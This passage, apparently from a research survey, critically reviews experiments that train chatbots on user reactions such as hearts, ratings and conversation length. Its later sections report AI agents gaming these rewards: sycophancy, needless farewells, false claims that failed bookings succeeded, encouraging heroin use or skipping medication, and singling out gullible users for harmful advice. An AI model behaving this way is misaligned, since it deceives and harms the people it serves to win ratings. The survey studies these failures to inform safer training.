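These figures are uncertain because each behaviour percentage comes from only 200 replies. Controversial replies rose from 34 to 49. If we treat the two sets as independent samples, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. Unfriendly replies rose from 18 to 25, a difference that chance would match or exceed about 26% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the fall in controversial replies under the joy reward, where the probability is about 1%.

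The leads may also be somewhat inflated. Pang and colleagues began with 100 comparisons for each signal and collected another 100 only for the signals that were doing well, which favours signals that did well early by chance. Some of the benefit may come from choosing among 20 candidates, whichever signal is used. Compared with replies chosen by BlenderBot's own probability, the lead falls to 7.5 points for long messages and 4 for joyful ones.

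#### Reranking is a mild form of optimisation

Pang and colleagues used best-of-N sampling rather than reinforcement learning, so every reply was one BlenderBot might have generated anyway. With 20 candidates, the KL divergence from the starting policy is about 2.05. This is more than with Chai's four candidates but far less than reinforcement learning can produce.

The experiment therefore shows the direction in which each reward pushes an agent, but not how far training would push it. Jaques and colleagues' unpenalised agent shows that training can push an agent a long way. Pang and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning on their signals would need safeguards, because their classifiers make many mistakes. On a balanced test, the classifiers were right between 60% and 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

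They also tried to predict how many more messages or words the user would write in the conversation. No classifier reached 60% accuracy, so they dropped these signals. Like return visits, these signals are hard to tie to any one reply.

### Raters are not users

In both experiments, one group of people provided the reactions that trained the new agents, and a different group judged the agents. Jaques and colleagues paid raters to hold short conversations with the agents, so the raters had no purpose of their own against which to judge the result. Pang and colleagues' crowdworkers read a conversation between BlenderBot and someone else, then chose between two possible next replies.

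The crowdworkers' instructions also defined a good reply as "sensible, engaging, and friendly". This definition gave an advantage to rewards for joyful messages, because those rewards favour friendly replies, but the original users may have wanted something else. Pang and colleagues point out that an agent that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice or a painful event in someone's day.

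No user received the reranked replies, so the experiment can't show whether controversial replies keep people talking. The classifier predicts that they will, but it may be wrong about replies that are unusual in the log.

Using each log only once also hides any feedback loop. Training on most of Pang and colleagues' signals made BlenderBot ask more questions. If users tired of the questions, a second round of training on new conversations could correct the excess. If users got used to them, or if those who disliked them left, a second round would reinforce the habit. Pang and colleagues recommend deploying the new model and collecting user reactions again, but they did not do so.

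### BlenderBot goes back to the public

The BlenderBot team took that further step. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a plan to improve the chatbot using successive large batches of its users' conversations, without updating it during conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the result, BlenderBot 3x.

The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of 60,128 of the 227,637 logged conversations they analysed. Crowdworkers judged 75% of users' messages to be good in the ordinary conversations, but only 46% in the adversarial ones. For BlenderBot's replies, the figures were 86% and 77%. Training a smaller model to imitate the users' side of the log made its replies worse on the team's automatic measures.

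The way Meta launched the chatbot probably affected who used it. Far fewer people were hostile in a small trial that the company advertised before the release than afterwards. After the release and the press coverage, many conversations turned to divisive politics and to Facebook and its chief executive. A reward model trained on the trial conversations would have had to score conversations with a very different public a few weeks later, although the chatbot had not caused the change.

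#### How much users' ratings told the team

Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and say what was wrong with it. Crowdworkers agreed with these ratings only loosely. They approved of 90% of the replies that users had liked, 83% of those that users had not rated, and 53% of those that users had marked as nonsensical. In adversarial conversations, a thumbs-up was still associated with higher approval, but only by about 4 percentage points.

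Xu and colleagues trained reward models on ratings from users and from crowdworkers. A model trained on about 94,000 user ratings classified replies as good or bad with 80.7% accuracy, and leaving out users whose ratings looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker ratings reached 88.8%. But crowdworkers had also labelled the test replies, which favours the model trained on their ratings, so the result does not show that crowdworkers were better than users at judging which replies were useful.

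The final reward model combined both kinds of rating with existing safety data. The team used it to label replies as good or bad, then trained BlenderBot to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. They did this three times, adding new replies from the latest version after each round. Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies to be good, and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the three rounds.

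The team then put BlenderBot 3x on the public website. Users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for the original, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. These figures come from only 957 conversations, but crowdworkers also judged the new version better overall. The two groups disagreed on some details, such as nonsensical replies, which crowdworkers found less often than in the original and users marked slightly more often.

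Xu and colleagues' study is the best evidence from recorded conversations that developers can improve a chatbot using a log full of hostile users. It doesn't show that users' reactions alone would have been enough, because the reward model also learned from crowdworkers. Training with the general reward also didn't make the chatbot safer. In tests with a smaller model, the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after this training. To fix this, Xu and colleagues needed to train the chatbot separately on when to change the subject.

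The researchers also released the new version to the public only once and did not retrain it on the reactions it received, so the study can't show whether repeated retraining would have changed the chatbot's users or driven some of them away.

### Newer logs and models

These chatbots are far weaker than current assistants, and people used them mostly for small talk. More recent studies use conversations in which people ask for help with writing, code or facts. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on WildChat, a public collection of GPT chats that Liu and colleagues also studied. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% contained negative feedback and 1% contained positive feedback.

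To get enough positive examples, Peng and colleagues treated a related follow-up question as a sign that the user was engaged and therefore fairly satisfied. This is more selective than rewarding any further message, but it has some of the same weakness, since a person may ask a related question either because the answer was interesting or because it was incomplete.

Peng and colleagues ended up with 186,000 labelled replies. On standard tests, the resulting reward model did about as well as models trained on paid raters' comparisons. On a test in which the worse answer has the more appealing style, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of those models. They suggest that users complain when an answer is long and wrong, so a reward model trained on their complaints learns not to favour length. They also found that, with the same number of labels, data from more users gave a better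 reward model.

But a few bad labels had a large effect. Users sometimes complained when a model had rightly refused a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues used another model to find and correct 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. With the correction, the reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5% without it. But on harmless requests, it scored a helpful answer above a refusal only 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

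Praise has a related problem, since some users praise models for breaking their rules. In both collections that Liu and colleagues studied, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average.

Peng and colleagues also used their reward model to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When they scored replies the Llama model had written before training, its average over six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. When they scored new replies it wrote during training, the average rose to 62.6. They attribute the difference to distribution shift, since the old replies no longer resembled what the model was writing. The second method also drew eight replies per prompt instead of four, so the comparison was not quite even.

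Although the trained model's replies were new, no user saw them, and the reward model was fixed. The study also used benchmarks instead of human raters, so it can't show whether the people in WildChat would have preferred the new model.

Neither study repeats Pang and colleagues' comparison of rewards for keeping people talking, so the best evidence from recorded conversations about such rewards still comes from a chatbot released in 2022. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also used a fixed dataset, training models on users' conversations and their written feedback. The paper predicts major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users, but leaves that experiment to future work.

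## Experiments on live users

Recorded conversations can show which replies an agent will favour after training, but not how people will react once the agent starts giving those replies. To find that out, a developer has to release the trained agent. Most live tests are A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version. The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so any later difference too large to be due to chance must be an effect of the new version.

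Live experiments give more direct evidence about real users than any other design, but they cover only the outcomes the developer records during the test. The tests described here ran for between twelve hours and two months, and no one asked users later whether the conversations had done them any good.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. To see whether this reaction was worth training on, Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for differences such as the number of prompts each user had sent. Users who hearted a share of replies ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

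Ten percentage points is a big difference when only about 0.1% of replies get a heart. For someone who received ten replies on the first day, it means one more heart. The result is also only a correlation. People who like the assistant immediately are likely both to give hearts and to come back, so persuading someone else to give a heart wouldn't necessarily make that person return.

The researchers then trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether users would give a reply a heart. Given a reply with a heart and a reply without one, the model scored the hearted reply higher about 85% of the time. They also checked whether it could predict how users would react to a new version of the assistant. Meta had already compared ten versions in A/B tests, none of them trained to attract hearts. Han and colleagues averaged the reward model's scores for each version's replies to the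 same 10,000 prompts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often live users gave hearts.

A developer can use a reward model this accurate to spot a bad release before any user sees it. But none of the ten versions had been trained to raise the reward model's scores, so the test could not show whether the scores would stay accurate for versions that had.

For the main experiment, the team trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Training for all three used a weight of 0.7 on a reward model for helpfulness and 0.3 on one for safety, both based on paid annotators' judgements. The weight on predicted hearts was zero for the baseline version, 0.1 for the "moderate" version and 0.3 for the "aggressive" version. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

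| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies to test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million prompts. Almost 99.9% of replies still got no heart, so the test is weak evidence of how most users felt about most replies.

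Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. In the standard formula for reward models trained on comparisons, only the difference between two scores matters. The aggressive version's score fell by 0.25, which means that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring reply about 56% of the time. That loss is noticeable but not drastic. The score also comes from a model of annotators' preferences, and the paper does not report whether live users found the replies less helpful.

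#### Where the farewells came from

The aggressive version said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When one user kept typing gibberish, it answered every message with another "bye". One reply that the reward model scored highly was to a user who had just said hello. It greeted the user, said it had been nice chatting, and wished them a wonderful day.

Han and colleagues traced this to users' habit of giving hearts as they left. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. The reward model could learn to associate farewells with hearts, but it had no data to distinguish appropriate farewells from ones that cut the conversation short.

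Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas most of Pang and colleagues' rewards made BlenderBot ask more. Those rewards depended on the user's next message, which a question invites, but users can give a heart without replying.

However, the farewells account for only a small part of the extra hearts. Even if every additional "bye" earned hearts at the doubled rate, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Sign-offs without the word may have added something, but most of the 28% increase probably came from the change in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

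It's harder to say whether the new tone was a fault. Someone who wants company may prefer a warmer assistant. But the reward model was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, so a warm reply could score well even when it was inaccurate. The model also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the data that penalised refusals, with little success, and relied on the safety reward instead.

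The main problem appears to be the hearts rather than the reward model's predictions of them. The average predicted score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the margins of error of the live results. The reward model therefore still predicted hearts reasonably well for agents trained to raise its scores. By the definitions used earlier, this is objective misspecification with little sign of distribution shift.

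Han and colleagues judged that the moderate version struck a healthy balance, because its helpfulness score fell only slightly while its predicted hearts rose strongly. They also saw no repeated goodbyes in it, although its share of replies containing "bye" had nearly tripled. They suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should allow a farewell at the end of a chat but discourage one at the beginning.

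#### Were the gains larger than chance?

Meta randomised users, but the significance test treats every prompt as an independent trial. Some people give hearts freely and others never do, so ten prompts from one person carry less information than ten prompts from ten people. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, describe this as a common problem in online experiments. In the simplest case, where every user sends m prompts, the true variance is larger than the calculated one by a factor of

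1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same user. In a simulation with groups of very different sizes, Deng and colleagues found that ignoring the grouping gave a standard error of 0.0052 when the true figure was 0.0090.

The aggressive version's 28% gain is very probably real, but the moderate version's 9.7% gain may not be. The published 95% interval for the moderate version runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and it would include zero if the true variance were just 17% larger than Han and colleagues assumed. With ten prompts per user, a within-user correlation of 0.02 would increase the variance by that much. The interval for the aggressive version runs from 18.7% to 37.4%, and the variance would have to be about nine times larger for it to include zero.

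A more important gap is that Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the three versions, even though they chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to stay. They acknowledge that the farewells may earn hearts in the short term but reduce longer-term engagement. Meta could have tested this in the same experiment by checking which users were still active two weeks later.

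### A reward that rose while engagement fell

Meta has published a longer series of live tests on a different product, the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released eight new versions and compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day A/B test.

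The team's stated goal was engagement, which it measured in two ways. "Breadth" is how regularly users engaged with the characters during the week, averaged over everyone in the group. "Depth" is total engagement per person, counting only people who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions raised both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

Depth can be misleading because it leaves out people who stopped using the product. Suppose half the users send 20 messages a week and the other half send 2, for an average of 11. If a new version drives away all the light users, depth rises to 20 although nobody is talking more. Breadth would fall, so a rise in both measures is more convincing than a rise in depth alone.

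Users' reactions had only a minor role in the training. The main reward came from annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging, because Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They used only continuation and thumbs-up, and only to select examples for the model to imitate. They describe the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

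The twelfth version was the exception among the eight. Before each release, the team calculated how often a reward model rated the new version's replies above the old version's. Successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. The twelfth scored 70.7% on prompts from real users, which looked like the biggest improvement so far, but in the live test breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

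The twelfth version had received only 43.7% in a separate comparison based on internal testers' conversations, which was a warning sign. Its replies also contained unusually many emoji. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the agent towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now aim for a score of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a danger sign.

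Gao and colleagues also found a proxy rising while the real outcome fell, but they used a model in place of human raters, whereas the outcome here came from real people. This result comes from only one release, and a version usually differs from its predecessor in several ways, so something else may have contributed to the drop. A threshold based on eight releases of one product also may not suit another developer.

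#### Fresh prompts and old prompts

In the same series, Nie and colleagues tested distribution shift directly. They trained two agents from the same starting point, one on prompts from users' conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the agent trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Agents are trained on the reply at the end of each recorded conversation, so an agent trained on old prompts learns to continue conversations shaped by earlier versions.

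Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One model, trained on data up to late September 2024, was tested on pairs of replies that annotators compared while chatting with the agents in later months. It predicted their choices only 50% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. A model trained on data up to late December reached 67% on the December comparisons, which is still modest because people often disagree about which reply is more engaging. Changing instructions are unlikely to be the main reason for the loss of accuracy, since the team deliberately kept its instructions to annotators stable.

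These results support frequent retraining if the aim is to keep engagement rising. They can't show whether the people who chatted more were better off, because the experiments compared every version on the same two measures.

### Longer conversations or more returning users

Chai's experiments were an earlier, simpler attempt to raise engagement. Irvine and colleagues left the chatbot unchanged and used best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model chooses among several candidate replies, usually four. They first measured each reward model's effect on conversation length over about twelve hours. If it did better than the previous best, they ran a second test with at least 10,000 new users in each group and tracked who came back over the next thirty days.

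Rewarding engagement reportedly made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%. The 70% figure appears in the summary but not in the results tables, where the largest increase from adding a reward model is about 51%, or 54% when the team also switched to a better chatbot. Sampling 16 replies instead of 4 lengthened conversations by a further 14%, which may explain the discrepancy.

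Chai's most informative test compared three reward models. One was trained to predict that the user would continue the conversation, another that the user would not press the button for a new reply, and the third both together. The table shows the change after thirty days, compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users active on day 30 |
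|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation increased conversation length far more than rewarding replies that users left alone did, but it improved retention only half as much. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points either way, so the two intervals don't overlap. A company that chose between the rewards by conversation length would have kept fewer users, which is a worse commercial result. The effect on retention was still growing at day 30, roughly with the logarithm of the number of days, so a week-long test would have understated it.

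It isn't obvious why the labels differed so much. Perhaps pressing the button is a fairly clear sign of dissatisfaction, while someone who sends another message may be enjoying the chat or arguing. But the reward model trained on the button did not reduce button presses any more than the others did, so that explanation is incomplete.

Star ratings were a weak reward. Of the users who gave a rating, 84% chose the maximum of four stars, so the ratings did little to distinguish good replies from very good ones. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error. One that predicted ratings of at least three stars, and so mainly learned to avoid bad replies, lengthened conversations by 9.8%.

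#### What conversation length leaves out

Half of the conversations on Chai's app had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. These extreme values keep the average unstable however much data the company collects, so Irvine and colleagues averaged only the conversations of up to 100 messages.

This is a reasonable way to get a stable number, but it removes the longest conversations, where compulsive use would be most likely to appear. A reward that turned some 90-message conversations into 900-message ones could even lower the measured average. The company's pricing also affected the figures, because people on the free service could send only 70 messages a day and many conversations stopped at exactly that length.

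The team also found that deliberately delaying each reply by one second made conversations 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A/B tests can detect effects this small, but these results also show that conversation length depends on more than the quality of what the chatbot writes.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back. They did not measure whether users benefited, such as by asking whether they felt less lonely or would have preferred to spend the time differently. Requests for a new reply fell by about 8%, which suggests that users disliked individual replies less often but doesn't show whether the extra conversation was good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how engagement and benefit can diverge.

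### Google's animal conversations

Google tested a different kind of agent in December 2021 and January 2022. If someone asked Google Assistant what a lion sounds like, the agent would answer and try to start a conversation about animals. Separate components proposed facts, sounds, quizzes and questions, and a policy chose which to combine into a reply. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022) compared eight policies trained by Q-learning with an older one that picked whatever seemed best for the current reply.

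The rewards came from a dozen paid raters, not from users. The raters had held about 20,000 conversations with the agent and scored each part of its replies from −3 to 7. Q-learning trains the agent to maximise its total score over the rest of the conversation. Because any suitable remark earned a positive score, a longer conversation could earn a higher total. The objective therefore favoured keeping people talking, even though nobody had set length as a goal.

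The most successful policy made conversations about 32% longer according to the paper's text, or 30% according to its tables. Explicit thanks and praise from users rose by 32%, while messages such as "stop" and "shut up" fell by 18%. But non-cooperative replies, such as answering "no" when the agent offered to talk about cheetahs, rose by 112%.

Cohen and colleagues see these refusals as a side effect of a good strategy. The new policy ended 20% more of its turns with a question. In conversations about animal facts, it had 60% more turns that moved on to another animal, although across all conversations it had 13% fewer. Users who turned down one animal often chose another and carried on. In their view, the refusals helped the agent find out what people wanted, and the increase in praise shows that people were happier overall.

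Their figures partly support this. The share of questions that users accepted fell by 9.5%. Together with the other percentages, this implies that for every 100 questions they answered, users of the old policy accepted about 89 and declined 11. With the same amount of use, users of the new policy would have answered about 119, accepting 96 and declining 23. Asking more questions would alone have raised refusals by only about a fifth, so most of the increase came from users declining a larger share of what the agent offered.

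That could still be a good trade-off for users, and the fall in complaints suggests that few of them minded. But the length figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a question adds a turn to the conversation whether the user answers "yes" or "no". The agent could also end a conversation when it rated its next reply too low, so some of the difference in length may reflect how often each policy ended conversations rather than how long people wanted to stay.

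#### Raters and users preferred different policies

Before the live test, raters held 200 conversations with each policy and scored them on the same scale of −3 to 7. The table compares their scores with users' reactions for three of the policies. The percentages are changes from the older policy, which raters scored at 5.67.

| Policy | Raters' score | Length | Praise | Complaints | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
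| Q-learning (the one Google deployed) | 5.17 | +30% | +32% | −18% | +112% |
| Same method, held closer to the recorded conversations | 6.48 | +3.6% | +42% | −7% | +75% |
| Q-learning that also retrained the language model | 6.53 | −0.7% | −6% | +27% | +41% |

The raters gave their lowest score to the policy that had the longest conversations with users, and their highest to the one that drew the most complaints. Cohen and colleagues think that raters judge each reply mostly on its own, so they like a cautious agent that real users find dull. Raters may also continue a conversation after it has become awkward, because it is their job.

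The choice among policies also depended on the measure. Users praised the second policy in the table more than the one Google deployed, but also complained about it slightly more. The paper gives no margins of error for these changes, and explicit praise and complaints were far rarer than other replies, so the difference may be due to chance. Picking the best of eight policies also tends to overstate the winner's advantage, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

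### One robot and three rewards

A direct way to study misspecification is to change only the reward while keeping the agent and learning method the same, as Chai did when it compared labels. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) did this in *What you reward is what you learn* with a talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall. The robot stood beside the floor map, where it gave directions and chatted. Over 12 days it had more than 1,400 encounters with the public.

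A GPT-4 model wrote the robot's words, and the experiment did not train that model. The only thing the robot learned was which of six speaking styles to use: slow, normal or fast, each in a concise or a detailed form. An encounter counted as a success in one of three ways, depending on the reward in use:

- **Rating.** The visitor gave at least 6 out of 7 for satisfaction.
- **Closing.** The conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye.
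- **Two turns.** The visitor spoke at least twice, with a reply from the robot in between.

Visitors entered their ratings on a tablet. For the other two rewards, three of the researchers watched a video feed and voted on whether each encounter had succeeded.

The learning method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each style, based on the results so far. Before each encounter, it draws one rate at random from each range and uses the style with the highest draw. It therefore often uses styles that have done well, but it still occasionally tries styles with few trials because their ranges are wide.

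The robot learned to speak differently under each of the three rewards. With the rating reward it mostly spoke at normal speed. With the closing reward it used normal, concise speech most often, though three other styles did nearly as well. With the two-turn reward it favoured slow, concise speech and fast, detailed speech. The sharpest contrast was in fast, detailed speech, which succeeded in 59.8% of encounters when success required only two turns and in none when it required a polite closing.

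Song and colleagues suggest that long answers raise new topics and make it harder to end the conversation neatly. That is plausible, but the zero result comes from only eight trials. They also ran the robot for 450 encounters in which it used all six styles about equally, and the results look very different.

| Style | Closing, while learning | Closing, equal use | Two turns, while learning | Two turns, equal use |
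|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 33% of 96 | 27% | 60% of 198 | 41% |
| Slow, detailed | 0% of 9 | 29% | 25% of 8 | 51% |
| Normal, concise | 39% of 148 | 24% | 56% of 99 | 47% |
| Normal, detailed | 36% of 105 | 43% | 50% of 18 | 64% |
| Fast, concise | 39% of 114 | 50% | 44% of 27 | 67% |
| Fast, detailed | 0% of 8 | 47% | 60% of 117 | 76% |

When the robot used all six styles equally often, 35 of its 74 encounters in the fast, detailed style reached a polite closing, the second-best result. The two fast styles did best on the closing and two-turn measures and in visitors' ratings. On this evidence, any of the three rewards would have taught the robot to speak quickly.

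Part of the explanation is how the learning method collects its data. Each style began with about five trials. With the closing reward, fast, detailed speech failed in all five, so the robot tried it only three more times. About 36% of all encounters succeeded under that reward. Even if all six styles had succeeded at that rate, the chance that at least one would fail its first five trials would have been roughly 50%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that many standard methods of this kind underestimate success rates on average. The method seldom retries an option that starts with bad luck, so that option's average tends to stay too low, but it keeps using an option that starts with good luck until the average falls towards the true rate. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates the size of this bias for widely used algorithms.

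Bad luck may not fully explain the eight failures in a row, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the true rate was 47%. Song and colleagues point out that most of the equal-use encounters took place on holidays and most of the others on weekdays, when different people visit the mall, so they left the comparison out of their main analysis. If the different visitors explain the result, the study is an example of distribution shift, since a style that looked useless on a weekday would have been one of the best on a holiday.

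The visitors may also have differed between the three rewards, because the team ran two reward conditions at a time on different floors of the mall and did not assign visitors to them at random. This experiment is weak evidence for the claim in the study's title, though the claim may well be true, and the theory of misspecified rewards gives good reason to expect it.

### Tests that only the company can check

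We can see the weakness in the robot study because Song and colleagues published the number of trials and successes for every style. The companies with far more users have published much less. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from the chart that supports their correlation of 0.95. Nie and colleagues define depth as an "aggregate engagement measure" without specifying whether it counts messages, minutes or something else. Irvine and colleagues released their training data, but their paper has the letter X where some results should be.

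Only the companies can repeat these tests, because only they can assign their users to different versions. Outsiders also can't find out how many tests the companies ran but did not describe. These limits matter most for claims that favour the product, such as a rise in retention. The reported failures are easier to believe, because Meta gained nothing commercially by publishing the compulsive farewells or the version that lost engagement, and both fit the theory's predictions.

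A company that has assigned users at random can compare the groups on any outcome it collects, so secrecy does not explain why these studies lack evidence on benefit. Some weeks later, the company could ask a few thousand people in each group whether the advice had worked or whether they wished they had used the chatbot less. Such a survey would cost little compared with training the models. Because assignment was random, the company could attribute any difference between the groups' answers to the version they used, provided that similar people in each group replied.

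## Experiments with simulated users

Live tests show how people react to a trained agent, but no developer could responsibly run one to find out whether an agent learns to encourage drug use. Researchers can study this without harming anyone by using simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person, answer the agent and rate its replies. The researchers also know things that a company's logs leave out, such as whether a booking really failed and which users would reward bad advice. But simulated users' reactions come from a model and its instructions, so the results apply to real users only as far as they react the same way.

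### Training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. They used four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** A user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence, to a therapy chatbot.
- **Booking.** A user wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket, but the agent's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
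- **Advice on actions.** A user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication, and later reports what they did.
- **Politics.** A user with a strong ideology asks for the agent's opinion.

| Setting | Topics | Opening prompts | Turns | What earned a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | 1 | Support for the urge |
| Booking | 4 | 12,800 | 2 | No mention of an error |
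| Advice on actions | 8 | 25,600 | 2 | A happy user, which the harmful action produced |
| Politics | 4 | 12,800 | 1 | Agreement |

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the 128,000 opening prompts. In each round of training, the current version of the agent held new conversations, and a model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits user feedback because it needs only single replies marked good or bad, not pairs of replies to the same message. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

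Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users in three of the settings. GPT-4o-mini simulated them in the advice setting, where Llama's simulated users were not realistic enough, and evaluated most of the results.

### What the agent learned

Before training, the agent behaved well except in some of its advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In the therapy setting, the agent told a chef who had previously overdosed that taking a little heroin before a food critic's visit was a great idea. In the advice setting, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. In the politics setting, it praised Stalin's use of force to a user who had asked whether violence is sometimes necessary.

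In the booking setting, the agent learned three ways to avoid mentioning the error. It falsely told users that the booking had gone through, tried to talk them out of booking, or carried on as if nothing had happened, for example by asking for more details. These behaviors are an example of the problem that users can't see all of an agent's work, which affected every user in this setting.

Repeated rounds of training can make a behaviour common even if the starting policy almost never showed it. In the business-plan example, one round with β = 0.1 raised flattery from one reply in a thousand to about 4%. If the developer takes the result as the new starting policy and trains again with the same reward, flattery rises to about 47%, and after a third round to 95%. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that their method is good at finding small changes to harmless replies that raise the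 rating.

Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful, even though the researchers tuned their training less carefully. All the models tested are far weaker than the best assistants of 2026. A more capable model might resist the bad incentive better, or it might find better ways to exploit it.

### When only 2% of users reward bad advice

Many people who confide in a chatbot would rate honest advice highly. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Exploitable users ("gameable" in the paper) rated a reply highly if it supported their harmful urge, and the others rated it highly if it discouraged the urge. The agent also received notes on each user, as a commercial chatbot with a memory feature does. The notes described exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others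 as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the agent learned to give them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. In one example, the trained agent responded to a man who had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. When notes described him as independent, the agent praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When the notes described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

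The way the researchers selected conversations may have helped the agent learn from so few exploitable users. If these users all gave sensible advice very low ratings, their conversations would make up 2% of the total but as much as a third of the lowest-rated sixteenth. Real feedback may have a similar bias if people with strong reactions are more likely to press a feedback button.

This kind of targeting is a particular risk of training on users' reactions, because the person who rates the reply is also the person the agent is talking to. An agent usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

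#### How plain do the clues have to be?

Telling the agent that a user is gullible makes targeting easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues. In one test, the agent's notes on each user differed only in that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The agent learned to target users who liked red, and learned faster than when the notes called exploitable users gullible. The researchers think the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

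In another test, there were no notes and both kinds of user opened with the same messages, so the agent could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

However, half of the users in these extra tests were exploitable, which makes weak clues much more useful. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much reward from an exploitable user as it loses with anyone else. The reply then increases expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. If half of users are exploitable, any clue pointing that way is enough, but if only 2% are, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. At 2%, an agent that distinguished users only as well as in the test with identical openings would be wrong about 93% of the people it gave harmful advice to, and their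 ratings would discourage such advice.

So the 2% result depends on clear clues about which users are in the minority. In the version published in 2025, Williams and colleagues write that models "can" learn through training to target such a minority, where the earlier version had "will". They add that the incentive depends partly on how easy these users are to identify.

### Two safeguards that backfired

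#### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of good and bad replies, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when these datasets supplied 75% of the training data.

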